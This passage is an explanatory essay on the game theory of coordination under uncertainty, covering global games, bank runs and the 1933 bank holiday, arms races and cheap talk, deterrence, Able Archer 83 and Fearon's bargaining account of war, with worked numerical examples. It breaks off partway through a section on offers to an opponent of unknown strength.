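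## How small private doubts about the danger lead to the unsafe choice

The two generals agreed about the battle and doubted only whether a message had got through. Even with perfect communications, rivals who face a common danger can be uncertain because each relies on its own, slightly different estimate of that danger. These small differences can be enough to make both press on when both would prefer mutual restraint.

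Economists study such situations as global games, in which the players face one of a range of possible games and each observes which one it is with a small private error. Carlsson and van Damme (1993) showed in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* that in games with two players and two actions, a vanishingly small error makes both players choose the risk-dominant action.

### The restraint game with private error

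We can add a number *b* to every payoff from pressing on, with *b* lower when the danger is greater. Greater danger then lowers a side's payoff from pressing on by the same amount whether or not the other side also presses on. When *b* is 0, the payoffs are those of the original game.

| | Other side restrains | Other side presses on |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Press on | 3 + *b* | 2 + *b* |

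Because pressing on is now worth *b* more whatever the other side does, the critical confidence changes from 2/3 to (2 + *b*)/3.

Suppose first that *b* is common knowledge. Each side does better to show restraint if *b* is below −2 and to press on if *b* is above 1, whatever the other side does. If *b* is between −2 and 1, mutual restraint and mutual pressing on are both equilibria, and the payoffs alone do not determine which one the two sides reach.

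Now suppose that East and West each have only a private estimate of *b*, which may be off by up to 0.1 either way. Every error in that range is equally likely, and the two errors are independent. Suppose also that neither side had reason beforehand to expect one value of *b* more than another (a diffuse prior). Each side then thinks the other's estimate is as likely to be above its own as below it.

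Suppose each side restrains itself when its estimate of *b* is below some cutoff and presses on when it is above. A side whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff thinks there is a one-half chance that the other will restrain itself. Restraint is then worth 2 and pressing on is worth 2.5 + *b*, so the side is indifferent only at −0.5, which is therefore the only equilibrium cutoff.

| Value of *b* | *b* is common knowledge | Small private errors |
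|---|---|---|
| Below −2 | Both restrain | Both restrain |
| −2 to −0.5 | Either outcome | Both restrain |
| −0.5 to 1 | Either outcome | Both press on |
| Above 1 | Both press on | Both press on |

Within 0.1 of the cutoff, the two sides may choose differently. The third row shows the original game, where *b* is 0. Each side knows that both prefer mutual restraint, but both still press on, and each gets 2 instead of 4. In the second row, private error instead removes the dangerous equilibrium.

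That argument assumed that both sides use a cutoff. A longer argument shows that rational players must. A side with an estimate above 1 presses on whatever it expects the other to do. A side with an estimate of 0.9 would hold back only if it were nearly 97 percent sure that the other would too. It can't be that sure, because there is a 12.5 percent chance that the other's estimate is above 1, so it also presses on. The same is true of every estimate above 0.86. Once each side knows that the other presses on above 0.86, it also presses on above 0.74, then above 0.64, and the limit keeps falling until it reaches −0.5. Similar reasoning from the other end shows that each side holds back below −2, then below steadily higher limits, up to the same point.

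A side with an estimate of 0 is certain that *b* is well below 1, and the other side also knows that *b* is below 1. But this is not common knowledge, so estimates above 1 still affect the first side's choice. The other side's estimate could be as high as 0.2, a side with that estimate would have to allow for one of 0.4, and five such steps reach 1.

Better estimates do not solve the problem. If the error is at most 0.01, the chain has more steps but the cutoff stays at −0.5. According to lecture slides from the University of Milano-Bicocca, the result breaks down only when the error is exactly zero, because each player is then certain that the other has seen the same thing. Similarly, a more reliable system made no difference in the e-mail game.

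Frankel, Morris and Pauzner proved that games with any number of players and actions also have a single outcome as the error shrinks to zero, provided that each player's incentive to do more rises as others do more. With more than two players or actions, however, that outcome may depend on fine details of the error.

The best-known application, by Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin in 1998, concerns traders who can sell a currency whose exchange rate a central bank is defending. *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2001) sets out the model. In a simple version, selling costs a trader 0.4 and brings in 1 if the defence fails, and a defence of strength 0.6 fails if at least 60 percent of traders sell. If the strength were common knowledge, any defence with a strength between 0 and 1 could either hold or fail. Suppose instead that each trader estimates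 the strength with a slight private error. A trader whose estimate is right at the cutoff between selling and not selling thinks every share of sellers from none to all is equally likely. That trader gives a defence of strength 0.6 a 0.4 probability of failing, so the expected gain from selling just covers the cost. The cutoff is therefore 0.6, and weaker defences fail while stronger ones hold. Raising the cost of selling to 0.5 would save defences with strengths between 0.5 and 0.6.

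### What a public signal changes

The side at the cutoff thought the other had a one-half probability of showing restraint because it had only its own estimate to go on. Suppose an inspector also announces an estimate of *b* to both sides. This estimate is as accurate as their private ones, and all the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1.

If the inspector's figure is 0 and West's own is 0.4, West's best guess of *b* is their average, 0.2. East's private estimate is probably also near 0.2, so West is about 95 percent sure that it is below 0.4. That is more than the critical confidence for a *b* of 0.2, which is 73 percent. So if both sides plan to hold back whenever their own estimate is below 0.4, West strictly prefers restraint even at the cutoff. The two sides could raise the cutoff to about 2, which an estimate would almost never exceed, so mutual restraint is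 an equilibrium again.

The inspector's figure makes restraint possible but not certain, because both sides could still press on. If each expects the other to press on unless its private estimate is below about −4, both will in practice always press on. To rule out this ambiguity whatever the inspector announces, the private estimates would have to be more than eight times as accurate as the public one.

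Heinemann and colleagues trace the general condition, that private information must be precise enough relative to public information, to work by Morris and Shin and by Christian Hellwig around 2000. This condition is not easy to apply. In *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (2007), Morris and Shin list the criticism that market prices, which players create by trading, are themselves public signals and can bring back multiple equilibria. They also ask how anyone can debate relative precision without knowing what the noisy signals represent in real life.

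Private error does not always produce a single outcome, even without a public signal. *Defense Feedback and Global-Game Selection* (Lukyanov and Yosifov, 2026) adds a large investor who can secretly help to defend a currency at a cost. The investor acts only when the defence is weak enough to need help but strong enough to be saved. Traders sell less readily when they expect more help, and either a high or a low expectation can prove correct. One numerical example has exactly three equilibria in which all traders use the same cutoff.

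Public signals also deserve more weight in such games than their accuracy alone justifies. West's estimate of *b* gave equal weight to the inspector's figure and its own private one, but West also needs to guess East's estimate. East will average the inspector's 0 with a private figure that West expects to be 0.2, so West's guess is 0.1. West's guess of what East thinks West's estimate is would be 0.05. Across these three estimates, the weight on the inspector's figure rises from one half to three quarters to seven eighths. A side that cares mainly about what its rival will do therefore has good reason to rely on the inspector, and if the inspector is wrong, both sides make the same mistake.

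Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer tested the extreme case in an experiment with random signals that carried no information about the payoffs. When the signals were public and conspicuous, participants coordinated on them anyway. Private signals could have the same effect if they were closely correlated, although following them was not an equilibrium. The more closely the signals agreed, and the easier they were to combine, the further they moved participants from the risk-dominant choice.

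### A test with students

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, compared public and private information. The details below come from the earlier working paper. In Frankfurt and Barcelona, 345 students played in groups of fifteen. Each chose repeatedly between a safe action with a fixed payoff and a risky one that paid *Y* points if enough of the group chose it, and nothing otherwise. The computer drew *Y* at random between 10 and 90. In most sessions, nine of the fifteen students had to choose the risky action for it to pay when *Y* was 44, and five when *Y* was 60. Everyone saw *Y* in some sessions, while in others each student saw a private figure up to 10 points too high or too low.

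The risky action resembles restraint because it succeeds only if others also choose it. The table gives the value of *Y* above which the risky action succeeded in sessions with these requirements and first-time players.

| | Safe payoff of 20 | Safe payoff of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Best equilibrium for the group | 20 | 50 |
| Global-game prediction, vanishing error | 44 | 64 |
| Global-game prediction, actual private error | 41.8 | 66.0 |
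| Observed, everyone saw *Y* | 40.5 | 52.8 |
| Observed, private figures | 44.2 | 54.7 |

The theory predicted some of the results well. About 92 percent of first-time players' choices fitted a sensible cutoff, and the cutoffs moved in the predicted direction when the payoffs changed. With private figures, the predicted cutoff was close when the safe payoff was 20. When the safe payoff was 50, it was more than ten points too high, so students took the joint risk much more readily than the theory predicted.

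Heinemann and colleagues found that private information made the risky action slightly rarer, raising the cutoff by about 2.5 points on a scale of 80 after allowing for other differences between sessions. Behaviour was consistent under public information, even though the existence of several equilibria might suggest otherwise. When everyone saw *Y*, a single value cleanly separated failures from successes in 24 of 26 sets of rounds, compared with 9 of 24 with private figures. The theory also predicts that the risky action will succeed more often when the private error is larger, but the students' behaviour went the other way.

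When information was public, each student acted as if every other student would take the risk with a probability of about two thirds, a simpler rule that requires no long chain of reasoning. Heinemann and colleagues arrived at that figure after seeing the data, so it still needs an independent test. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) cites a 2024 assessment by Heinemann that found only limited experimental support for the theory, and a 2021 study by Leif Helland and colleagues in which models with only a few steps of reasoning often explained behaviour better. The paper nevertheless uses a global game to analyse coups, partly because a model with one predicted outcome is much easier to fit to data.

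Small private doubts therefore do less harm among students than among perfect reasoners. The cutoff of −0.5 in the restraint game is better read as the point where restraint becomes fragile than as the point where it ends.

### Bank runs

A bank run is a disaster that depositors can avoid if enough of them leave their money in the bank. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the standard model in 1983. In a hypothetical example, a hundred depositors put in $100 each, and the bank lends out all $10,000. Each dollar lent returns $1.50 if the bank waits for the loan to mature, but only $1 if it calls the loan in early. Anyone who withdraws early gets $110. Twenty depositors will need their money early, and the other eighty can wait. Each depositor knows which kind they are, but the bank cannot tell.

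If only those twenty withdraw, the bank pays them $2,200. The remaining $7,800 grows to $11,700, or about $146 for each patient depositor, so waiting is better than taking $110. If everyone tries to withdraw, the money runs out after about ninety people, and anyone who has waited gets nothing. Both calm and panic are equilibria, and the panic ruins the bank even though its loans are good. Waiting remains the better choice as long as no more than 72 people withdraw, so the bank survives if at least 28 of the eighty patient depositors wait.

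Diamond and Dybvig considered two remedies. The bank can announce that it will stop paying after the twentieth withdrawal. Patient depositors then have nothing to fear, but the bank must know how many people really need their money. A government guarantee doesn't require that knowledge, and it makes waiting safe whatever other depositors do. If everyone believes in the guarantee, the government never has to pay for a panic.

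Itay Goldstein and Ady Pauzner later turned the model into a global game, in which each depositor has a slightly different private impression of the bank's loans. A run then occurs if the quality of the loans falls below a cutoff. Because depositors doubt each other, somewhat weak banks fail even when they could have survived.

### The bank holiday of 1933

Both remedies helped end the American banking panic of early 1933, which *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* (Silber, 2009) describes. On 14 February, the governor of Michigan closed every bank in the state to prevent the failure of one in Detroit. People elsewhere took this to confirm that banks were unsafe and rushed to withdraw cash. By 4 March, every state had closed banks or restricted withdrawals. According to Financial History (2023), President Hoover had refused to act without the public endorsement of President-elect Franklin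 Roosevelt, who insisted that he had no authority.

Roosevelt became president on 4 March and suspended all banking in the country the next day. Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act on 9 March. On the evening of 12 March, Roosevelt said on the radio that the Treasury would let only sound banks reopen, and that money was safer in one of them than under a mattress. The first banks reopened the next morning, and depositors stood in line to put their cash back.

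| Week ending | Currency held by the public |
|---|---|
| 8 February | $5.47 billion |
| 22 February | $5.70 billion |
| 8 March | $7.25 billion |
| 15 March | $6.98 billion |
| 29 March | $6.07 billion |

By the end of March, the public had returned two thirds of the $1.78 billion it had withdrawn since early February. When the stock exchange reopened on 15 March, the Dow Jones index rose 15.34 percent.

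Common knowledge may explain this. A depositor who heard the address could assume that the neighbours had heard it too, and so had less reason to fear that they would empty the bank. But a guarantee could also have reassured depositors without changing what they expected of each other, and Silber argues that the government had in practice guaranteed every deposit in the reopened banks.

The Emergency Banking Act let the regional Federal Reserve Banks issue new currency against a commercial bank's assets, so a reopened bank could pay out as much as its customers demanded. On 11 March, Roosevelt promised by telegram to ask Congress to cover any losses this caused the Reserve Banks. The public did not know about the telegram, but the *New York Times* reported that some bankers saw the act as a moral, if unofficial, guarantee of deposits.

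Silber makes a strong case for why the promise was credible. The official examination of the banks could hardly have reassured anyone who understood it, because nobody could separate sound banks from unsound ones in a week. The events in Michigan also suggest that publicity is not a sufficient explanation, because the announcement there was just as public but had no money behind it, and it started a panic.

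It is less clear that ordinary depositors knew of a guarantee. Silber grants that most Americans did not read the *New York Times*. Roosevelt did tell listeners about the new currency, so the address itself conveyed part of the guarantee. Raymond Moley, an adviser who helped draft the address, later wrote that the plan was to win over business and banking leaders first and the general public through them. If it worked that way, many people left their money in the bank because they expected others to, and the guarantee and that expectation reinforced each other. As in the invented bank, a minority of confident depositors could have made waiting safe for the rest.

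The two effects cannot be measured separately, because the act, the press reports and the address all came while the banks were shut, and nobody recorded what depositors believed about each other. A Treasury rule against withdrawals for hoarding may have kept some money in the banks, but it cannot explain why people brought so much back.

Other historians doubt that the holiday mattered much. Wigmore (1987), in *Was the Bank Holiday of 1933 Caused by a Run on the Dollar?*, emphasized the currency instead and reported that the Federal Reserve System lost $563 million in gold during the crisis. He and Peter Temin later argued that stocks recovered only when Roosevelt committed to inflation. Silber replies that they overlooked the jump in stock prices on 15 March, which was statistically significant even after allowing for the days without trading. But that jump reflects twelve days of news,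 and the *Chicago Tribune* also credited Roosevelt's planned cuts in federal spending. The return of currency to the banks is better evidence that depositors had regained confidence in them.

### Announcements by an interested party

Unlike the inspector in the restraint game, governments defending a currency or a banking system have a stake in the outcome, and their public actions can reveal what they know. Lukyanov (2025), in *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game*, models a policymaker who knows how strong the regime is and can make attacking it less rewarding, at a loss to itself. The weakest regimes cannot bear this loss and the strongest do not need to, so only those in between act. When one does, everyone learns that the regime is not among the weakest, and the attack stops.

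Because the act is public, it also makes several equilibria possible again, which differ in how forceful a measure people expect. If attackers have very accurate private information, the policymaker never benefits when people expect more forceful measures. If their information is poor, this expectation hurts the regimes that have to act but helps some stronger ones that do not, because people become less inclined to attack when they see no measure.

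Lukyanov also warns that a forceful measure can look like a sign of fear and encourage an attack. Closing Michigan's banks seems to have had this effect. But the warning goes beyond the formal result, because in the equilibria Lukyanov describes, the expected measure always deters everyone.

People may also fail to ask why they are being told something. In *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (2025), Lukyanov and Makhmudova model a regime and an opposition leader who both distort the private signals that citizens receive, and assume that citizens take those signals at face value. A regime on the verge of collapse then spends nothing on propaganda, while the opposition leader spends heavily. The more accurate the private signals are, the more the opposition leader distorts them. These results depend on the citizens' naivety, because citizens who understood both sides' incentives would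 try to correct for the distortion.

### Learning from neighbours

Roosevelt could address the whole country at once. Without such a channel, people might try to overcome their private doubts by sharing what they know with those around them. Rospuskova, Tamuz and Zhang (2026), in *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning*, found that sharing works in some networks but fails in others, even when everyone becomes almost certain of the facts.

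In one model, conditions are equally likely to be good or bad, and each person has one private clue that is more likely right than wrong. A risky action benefits a person only if conditions are good and all of that person's immediate neighbours take it too. Before choosing, each person sees the clues of everyone within a certain distance. As that distance grows, each person becomes nearly sure whether conditions are good.

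Suppose people stand in an endless line, and each sees their own clue and those of the hundred people on each side. Each person then shares all but one of these 201 clues with either neighbour. If the risky action requires high enough confidence, nobody takes it, however far people can see. But on an endless two-dimensional grid, people who can see far enough have an equilibrium in which they almost always take the risk when conditions are good. If they can see a hundred steps, each sees 20,201 clues, 201 of which are hidden from any given neighbour.

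Surprisingly, neighbours coordinate better when more of their clues differ, because a single hidden clue is hard to predict. On the line, someone whose evidence only just justifies the risk has to worry that the neighbour's one extra clue is unfavourable and that the neighbour will therefore play safe. The worried person then plays safe too, which raises the amount of evidence the next person needs, and the doubt passes down the line. On the grid, the average of the 201 hidden clues is much easier to predict, so a person with plenty of favourable evidence from every direction can be confident that the neighbours have it too.

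Rospuskova and colleagues compare the line to the e-mail game, with distance in place of the number of messages. In the model, everyone passes on their clues truthfully, which rivals might not do. Even if everyone is honest, a chain of contacts in which each link adds only a little new information can leave everyone well informed but unwilling to take the risk.

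## Fear of attack when neither side knows the other's intentions

The neighbours in the last model all wanted the same outcome and knew it. Armed rivals also have to consider that the other side may want to attack, or may expect an attack and intend to strike first. Even a slight suspicion can grow when each side takes the other's suspicion into account.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

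In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot for fear that the other will shoot first, and each knows that the other may be thinking the same way. Two states that could each gain from a surprise attack are in a similar position. Schelling asked whether rational calculation could turn a small chance of attack into a large one, as each side responded to the other's fear.

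His first model did not produce this effect, because fear in it either adds nothing to the original risk of attack or makes war certain. Peace is worth 1 to each side, attacking alone 0.5, being attacked −0.5 and a simultaneous attack 0. A side that decides to hold back may still attack, by mistake or out of irrationality, with a probability that both sides know. If that probability is 20 percent for each side and the other side intends to hold back, holding back is worth 0.64 on average and attacking 0.4. Both therefore hold back, and the risk from each stays at 20 percent. If the probability is above 50 percent for one side, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first side foresees this and attacks too.

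Fear can grow gradually if it affects how each side responds to warnings. A warning system may mistake seagulls for attacking aircraft, or fail to recognize a real attack. The less evidence a side requires before it retaliates, the more likely it is to respond to a false alarm. A side that thinks an attack has become more likely has reason to require less evidence, but this makes it more dangerous to its rival, which then has reason to do the same. In Schelling's model, this process may settle at a higher level of risk or keep escalating.

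Both sides would be safer if both required more evidence of an attack before responding, but neither can easily check what the other's commanders have orders to treat as an attack. Schelling therefore favoured measures that a rival can see. A side may benefit from paying to improve its rival's warning system, or from visibly reducing its own ability to attack by surprise. He compared the rivals to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault, where either should buy the other's padlock if the other can't afford one.

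### The security dilemma

Precautions that a rival can see may also frighten it. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines the security dilemma as the problem that many steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Bars on the windows protect a household without threatening its neighbors, but a navy strong enough to protect a country's shipping can also raid coasts and cut off other countries' trade. Before the First World War, Britain objected that Germany's new fleet could only be meant for attack. The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain closer to taking Berlin. But the Germans knew that Britain could seize their colonies and trade in any quarrel.

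Jervis thought the dilemma arose mainly from how badly a state fares if it holds back and the other side does not. If better defences raised the payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 1 in the restraint game, the critical confidence would fall to 1/2. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait for an aggressor to show its intentions. Austria had strong neighbours and would have been in grave danger by then, so it claimed a right to intervene in the affairs of other states.

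A state that is safe because it is stronger than all the others can still exploit them. Jervis therefore thought it best for a state to lose little if others cheated it, but a lot if cooperation broke down altogether.

Jervis used the stag hunt to explain the security dilemma, and thought arms races occurred partly because leaders did not understand the dilemma. But if it is common knowledge that both sides are in a stag hunt, rational leaders should be able to avoid an arms race. In Kydd's model of benign and hostile states, benign states need not arm even when they are unsure whether the other side is hostile, as long as hostile states are rare enough.

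### How a few aggressive types can make everyone arm

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two governments that decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. When governments can have many degrees of willingness to arm instead of two, even a very small share of aggressive types can start an arms race. The following payoffs are invented but have the same structure as those in the model.

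| | Other side does not arm | Other side arms |
|---|---|---|
| Do not arm | 0 | −1,000 |
| Arm | 2 − cost | −cost |

Each government knows its own reluctance to arm but not its rival's. The expense, moral objections and the value of other uses for the funds increase this reluctance, while private benefits such as prestige reduce it. Baliga and Sjöström assume that the two governments' levels of reluctance are independent, so a government learns nothing about its rival's from its own. In global games, however, the two sides' estimates are closely related because both concern the same danger.

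A government that thinks its rival will arm with probability *q* does better to arm if its own cost of arming is below 2(1 − *q*) + 1,000*q*. Suppose there are four types of government.

| Type | Share | Cost of arming | Chance that the rival has a lower number | Arming pays if the cost is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1 | 0% | 2 |
| 2 | 10% | 20 | 2% | 22 |
| 3 | 28% | 100 | 12% | 122 |
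| 4 | 60% | 300 | 40% | 401 |

1. Type 1 arms whatever it expects its rival to do, because even the small gain from being the only one armed exceeds its cost.
2. Type 2 would prefer that neither side armed. But there is a 2 percent chance that its rival is type 1, and at a cost of 20 it is worth arming against that risk.
3. Type 3 would not arm out of fear of type 1 alone. Because it knows that type 2 will arm as well, it faces a 12 percent risk, which is enough to make it arm.
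4. Type 4 is very reluctant to arm, but types 1 to 3 together make up 40 percent of possible rivals, so it arms too.

In 96 percent of pairings, neither government is type 1 and both would prefer that neither armed. Yet both always arm.

Baliga and Sjöström state the condition for a continuous range of types. Let *d* be the loss from being unarmed when the rival arms, and let *F*(*c*) be the probability that a government's cost is *c* or less. Arming is certain if

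*F*(*c*) × *d* ≥ *c* for every possible cost *c*.

If a government whose cost of arming is *c* expects every type with a lower cost to arm, it would lose *F*(*c*) × *d* on average by staying unarmed. When this loss is never smaller than the cost of arming, fear spreads to every type. For example, suppose that *d* is 1,000 and that every cost between 0 and 800 is equally likely. The expected loss is then always 1.25 times the cost, so the condition holds. If the gain from being the only one armed is 2, only 0.25% of types would arm whatever they expected the other side to do, but fear leads all the others to arm too. The same would happen with any smaller gain above zero.

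The contagion stops if too few types are on the verge of arming. If type 3's cost were 150 instead of 100, a 12 percent risk would not justify arming, and types 3 and 4 could both hold back. The condition also fails if each government can estimate its rival's cost closely enough. The model therefore requires considerable doubt about how reluctant the other side is to arm, but hardly any truly aggressive governments.

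Common knowledge of even one government's type can stop the contagion. If it is common knowledge that East is type 3, East has to fear only that West is type 1, and a 2 percent risk is not enough to make East arm. West knows this, so it can hold back too unless it is type 1. Both sides arming is still an equilibrium, but no longer the only one.

### Why a rival might believe cheap talk

Governments usually can't prove their type, but they can talk. Game theorists call messages cheap talk if they bind nobody and sending them doesn't itself change anyone's payoff. A treaty that no one can enforce is an example. Every type wants its rival to stay unarmed, so every type might send the same reassuring message, and nobody would learn anything from it. Aumann argued in 1990 that this makes communication particularly difficult in a stag hunt.

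It would not work for the tougher types to say "Hawk" and the more reluctant types to say "Dove". Saying "Hawk" would encourage the rival to arm, so type 1 would lie. Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which type 1 hides among the doves. In the example with four types, type 2 says "Hawk" and all the others say "Dove". The governments speak at the same time and then act as follows:

- after two Hawks, neither arms;
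- after one Hawk and one Dove, both arm;
- after two Doves, types 3 and 4 hold back, but type 1 arms.

Two Dove messages rule out type 2, so type 3 has to fear only type 1. The risk is then about 2.2 percent, down from 12 percent without talk, when it had to fear both types. Type 3's expected loss is now about 22 if it stays unarmed and 98 if it arms, so it doesn't arm. Type 4 has even less reason to arm.

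The messages are believable because no type gains by sending a different one. Type 1 will arm anyway and wants its rival unarmed. Saying "Dove" keeps 88 percent of rivals unarmed, compared with only 10 percent if it said "Hawk". Types 3 and 4 would end up in an arms race nine times out of ten if they said "Hawk".

Type 2 most wants to match its rival's action. If it says "Hawk", it always knows what its rival will do, and its average payoff is −18. If it said "Dove" and did not arm after hearing "Dove", type 1 would sometimes catch it unarmed, and type 2's average payoff would be −22. If it said "Dove" but armed anyway, its average payoff would be −18.24.

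| Type | Message | Average payoff without talk | Average payoff with talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dove | −1 | 0.76 |
| 2 | Hawk | −20 | −18 |
| 3 | Dove | −100 | −30 |
| 4 | Dove | −300 | −50 |

All four types do better with talk than without it. Both governments now stay unarmed about 78 percent of the time, and both arm 18 percent of the time. In the remaining 3.5 percent of cases, type 1 arms alone against a government that trusted it. Baliga and Sjöström prove that, with a continuous range of types, the probability of an arms race can be arbitrarily close to zero if the types that always arm are rare enough.

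Talk makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. There is always an equilibrium in which everyone ignores the messages, and Baliga and Sjöström found another in which the messages carry information but restraint prevails only about half the time. Talk also cannot help if the problem is a faulty warning system, or if the advantage of striking first is so large that both sides are in a prisoner's dilemma.

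The most aggressive governments in the model sound peaceful, while moderately tough ones sound threatening. This may seem odd, but Baliga and Sjöström offer historical parallels. In 1935, Hitler signed an agreement limiting the German fleet to 35 percent of the size of Britain's, but did not intend to respect it. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983 and later concluded successful arms control talks with it. The 1963 treaty banning some nuclear tests may have involved sincere doves on both sides. These cases illustrate all three strategies but don't test the model. In particular, Baliga and Sjöström give no case of two governments that reassured each other by both sounding tough.

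### When more weapons make peace harder

Weapons are a reason for fear in the arms race model, whereas deterrence theory holds that they provide safety by making war too destructive to be worth starting. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) shows when each view is right. In its model, two groups repeatedly choose between peace and attack, and the first attack starts a war.

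Each group has two possible motives for attacking. The predatory motive is what it would gain by attacking a peaceful rival instead of keeping the peace. The pre-emptive motive is what it would gain by attacking at the same time as its rival instead of suffering a surprise attack. If the value of peace is common knowledge, only the predatory motive matters. Peace is then possible whenever lasting peace is worth at least as much as a successful surprise attack. More weapons on both sides increase an attacker's losses even when the attack succeeds, so they always deter attacks.

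The result changes if each group has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the value of peace, as in a global game. Neither can then be sure that the other will see peace as worth keeping, so the pre-emptive motive matters too. With equal arsenals, peace survives only if the two motives add up to less than zero, so the critical confidence must be below one half. In the following invented example, lasting peace is worth 4 to each group.

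| Weapons on both sides | Attack first | Both attack | Suffer a surprise attack | Critical confidence | Can peace survive slight private doubts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1/3 | Yes |
| Medium | 2.5 | 1.5 | −1 | 5/8 | No |
| Overwhelming | −20 | −20 | −20 | 0 | Yes |

Medium weapons reduce the temptation to attack, but they make a surprise attack much worse for the victim, so each group has more reason to strike first out of fear. Overwhelming weapons remove both motives because everyone loses equally, whoever strikes first.

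Chassang and Padro i Miquel suggest that this could explain why nuclear weapons seem to have kept the peace during the Cold War while semi-automatic guns have fuelled civil wars in Africa. But these observations prompted the model, so they can't also be used to test it. The result for nuclear weapons also depends on the assumption that striking first brings almost no advantage once arsenals are large enough. A missile that could destroy the other side's command posts before that side could respond might restore the advantage.

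Private doubts also change how unequal strength and peacekeeping affect the chance of peace. If the value of peace is common knowledge, unequal strength always makes peace harder, because the stronger group has more to gain by attacking. With private doubts, inequality can help, because the stronger group has little to fear and the weaker one gains little by striking first. The weaker group must still have enough weapons to make attacking it unattractive. A promise that peacekeepers will arrive late encourages attack under common knowledge, because it shortens the war an attacker expects. With private doubts, the promise may help preserve peace by making a surprise attack less terrible for the victim.

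### Able Archer 83

In 1983, the Soviet Union had reason to fear a surprise attack. According to the ASPI Strategist's *America’s greatest intelligence failure?*, the Pershing II missiles that the United States was deploying in Europe could reach Moscow in five or six minutes. Reagan had announced a missile defence programme, and Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner.

That November, NATO practised the procedures for launching nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. The National Security Archive (2013), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, reported that the exercise had at least four components that similar earlier exercises lacked, although some accounts call it routine.

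Soviet intelligence had been looking for signs of an attack since 1981, when it began an operation known as RYaN. Moscow told its officers in Western capitals to watch for signs such as lights burning late in government buildings and unusual efforts to collect blood. Most such signs also have innocent explanations, so an officer ordered to find them could easily report something alarming but could hardly prove that no attack was coming. NATO knew that it was only practising, but Soviet observers could not be certain of that, and American officials did not know how seriously Soviet leaders took the danger.

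In 1990, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed the episode in a top secret report, which the National Security Archive (2015) later published. The board concluded that the United States might have unintentionally placed relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger", and it described the Warsaw Pact's response as "unparalleled in scale". It thought Soviet military leaders might have seriously feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack, and it believed some Soviet forces were preparing to pre-empt a NATO strike or to counterattack. According to The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare*, the Soviet Union raised its forces' alert levels and suspended air traffic during the exercise, and the alert ended when the exercise did.

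Other experts, including the historian Simon Miles, think that war was not near. American intelligence agencies reached differing conclusions at the time. An official editorial note published by the National Security Archive quotes reporting from 1983 and 1984 that doubted whether Soviet leaders were as worried as their propaganda suggested. The CIA also played down the danger in a 1984 review.

The National Security Archive gives the 1990 review particular weight because the board had access to American intelligence. That access makes the evidence for a large Soviet response fairly strong, but it could not show directly what Soviet leaders believed, and the board wrote only that they "may have been" seriously concerned. Forces preparing to pre-empt might have started a war over a false alarm, as in Schelling's model, whereas forces preparing to counterattack would have waited for NATO to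 strike. The Soviet government could have raised the alert and grounded aircraft either because it expected an attack or merely as a precaution, so these measures alone cannot settle the dispute.

Reagan came to take seriously the possibility that the Soviets were afraid, although his intelligence agencies remained divided. The National Security Archive quotes him wondering whether the Soviets were "scared of us" and saying he would like to discuss it with them face to face.

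## Hidden strength and resolve, and the failure to settle

The governments in the arms race model could only arm or hold back, so they could not bargain. Most rivals quarrel over something definite, such as a province or the missiles on an island, which they can divide or trade for something else. This should make war easier to avoid, because some deal will usually suit both sides better than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach such a deal.

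### The settlement that both sides prefer

Suppose a challenger claims a territory worth 100 from a defender. If they fight, the winner takes all of it and each side suffers damage worth 10. A challenger with a 0.4 chance of winning values war at 0.4 × 100 − 10, or 30, and the defender values it at 0.6 × 100 − 10, or 50. Together they expect 80 from a war, but they have 100 to divide without one. Both therefore do better with any settlement that gives the challenger between 30 and 50.

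Suppose the prize is worth 1, the challenger would win a war with probability *p*, and war would cost the challenger *c* and the defender *d*. The challenger prefers any share above *p* − *c* to war, and the defender would rather give up any share below *p* + *d* than fight. The gap between these limits is *c* + *d*, so as long as war costs anything, there are settlements that both sides prefer to war.

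The result assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake and that they can divide the prize. Fearon thought few disputes were truly indivisible, because states can pay each other or make concessions on other matters. Politics may still rule out a division. For example, probably nobody proposed alternating the Spanish throne between the two candidates in the dispute that led to the Franco-Prussian War.

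A government's expectation of gain therefore does not fully explain why it went to war, because it could have had the same gain without the losses of fighting if its rival had agreed to a settlement. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. If both sides in the example are certain of victory, each values war at 90, and no division of 100 satisfies both. But as Fearon points out, a rational government should take its rival's confidence as a sign that the rival knows something it does not, much as in Aumann's theorem on disagreement. Both could gain by sharing what they know, so a full explanation must include what stops them from doing so.

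### An offer to an opponent of unknown strength

Now suppose the challenger may be strong, with a 0.8 chance of winning, or weak, with a 0.4 chance. Only the challenger knows which.

| | Weak challenger | Strong challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger's value for war | 30 | 70 |
| Defender's value for war | 50 | 10 |
| Challenger's share in settlements both prefer | 30 to 50 | 70 to 90 |

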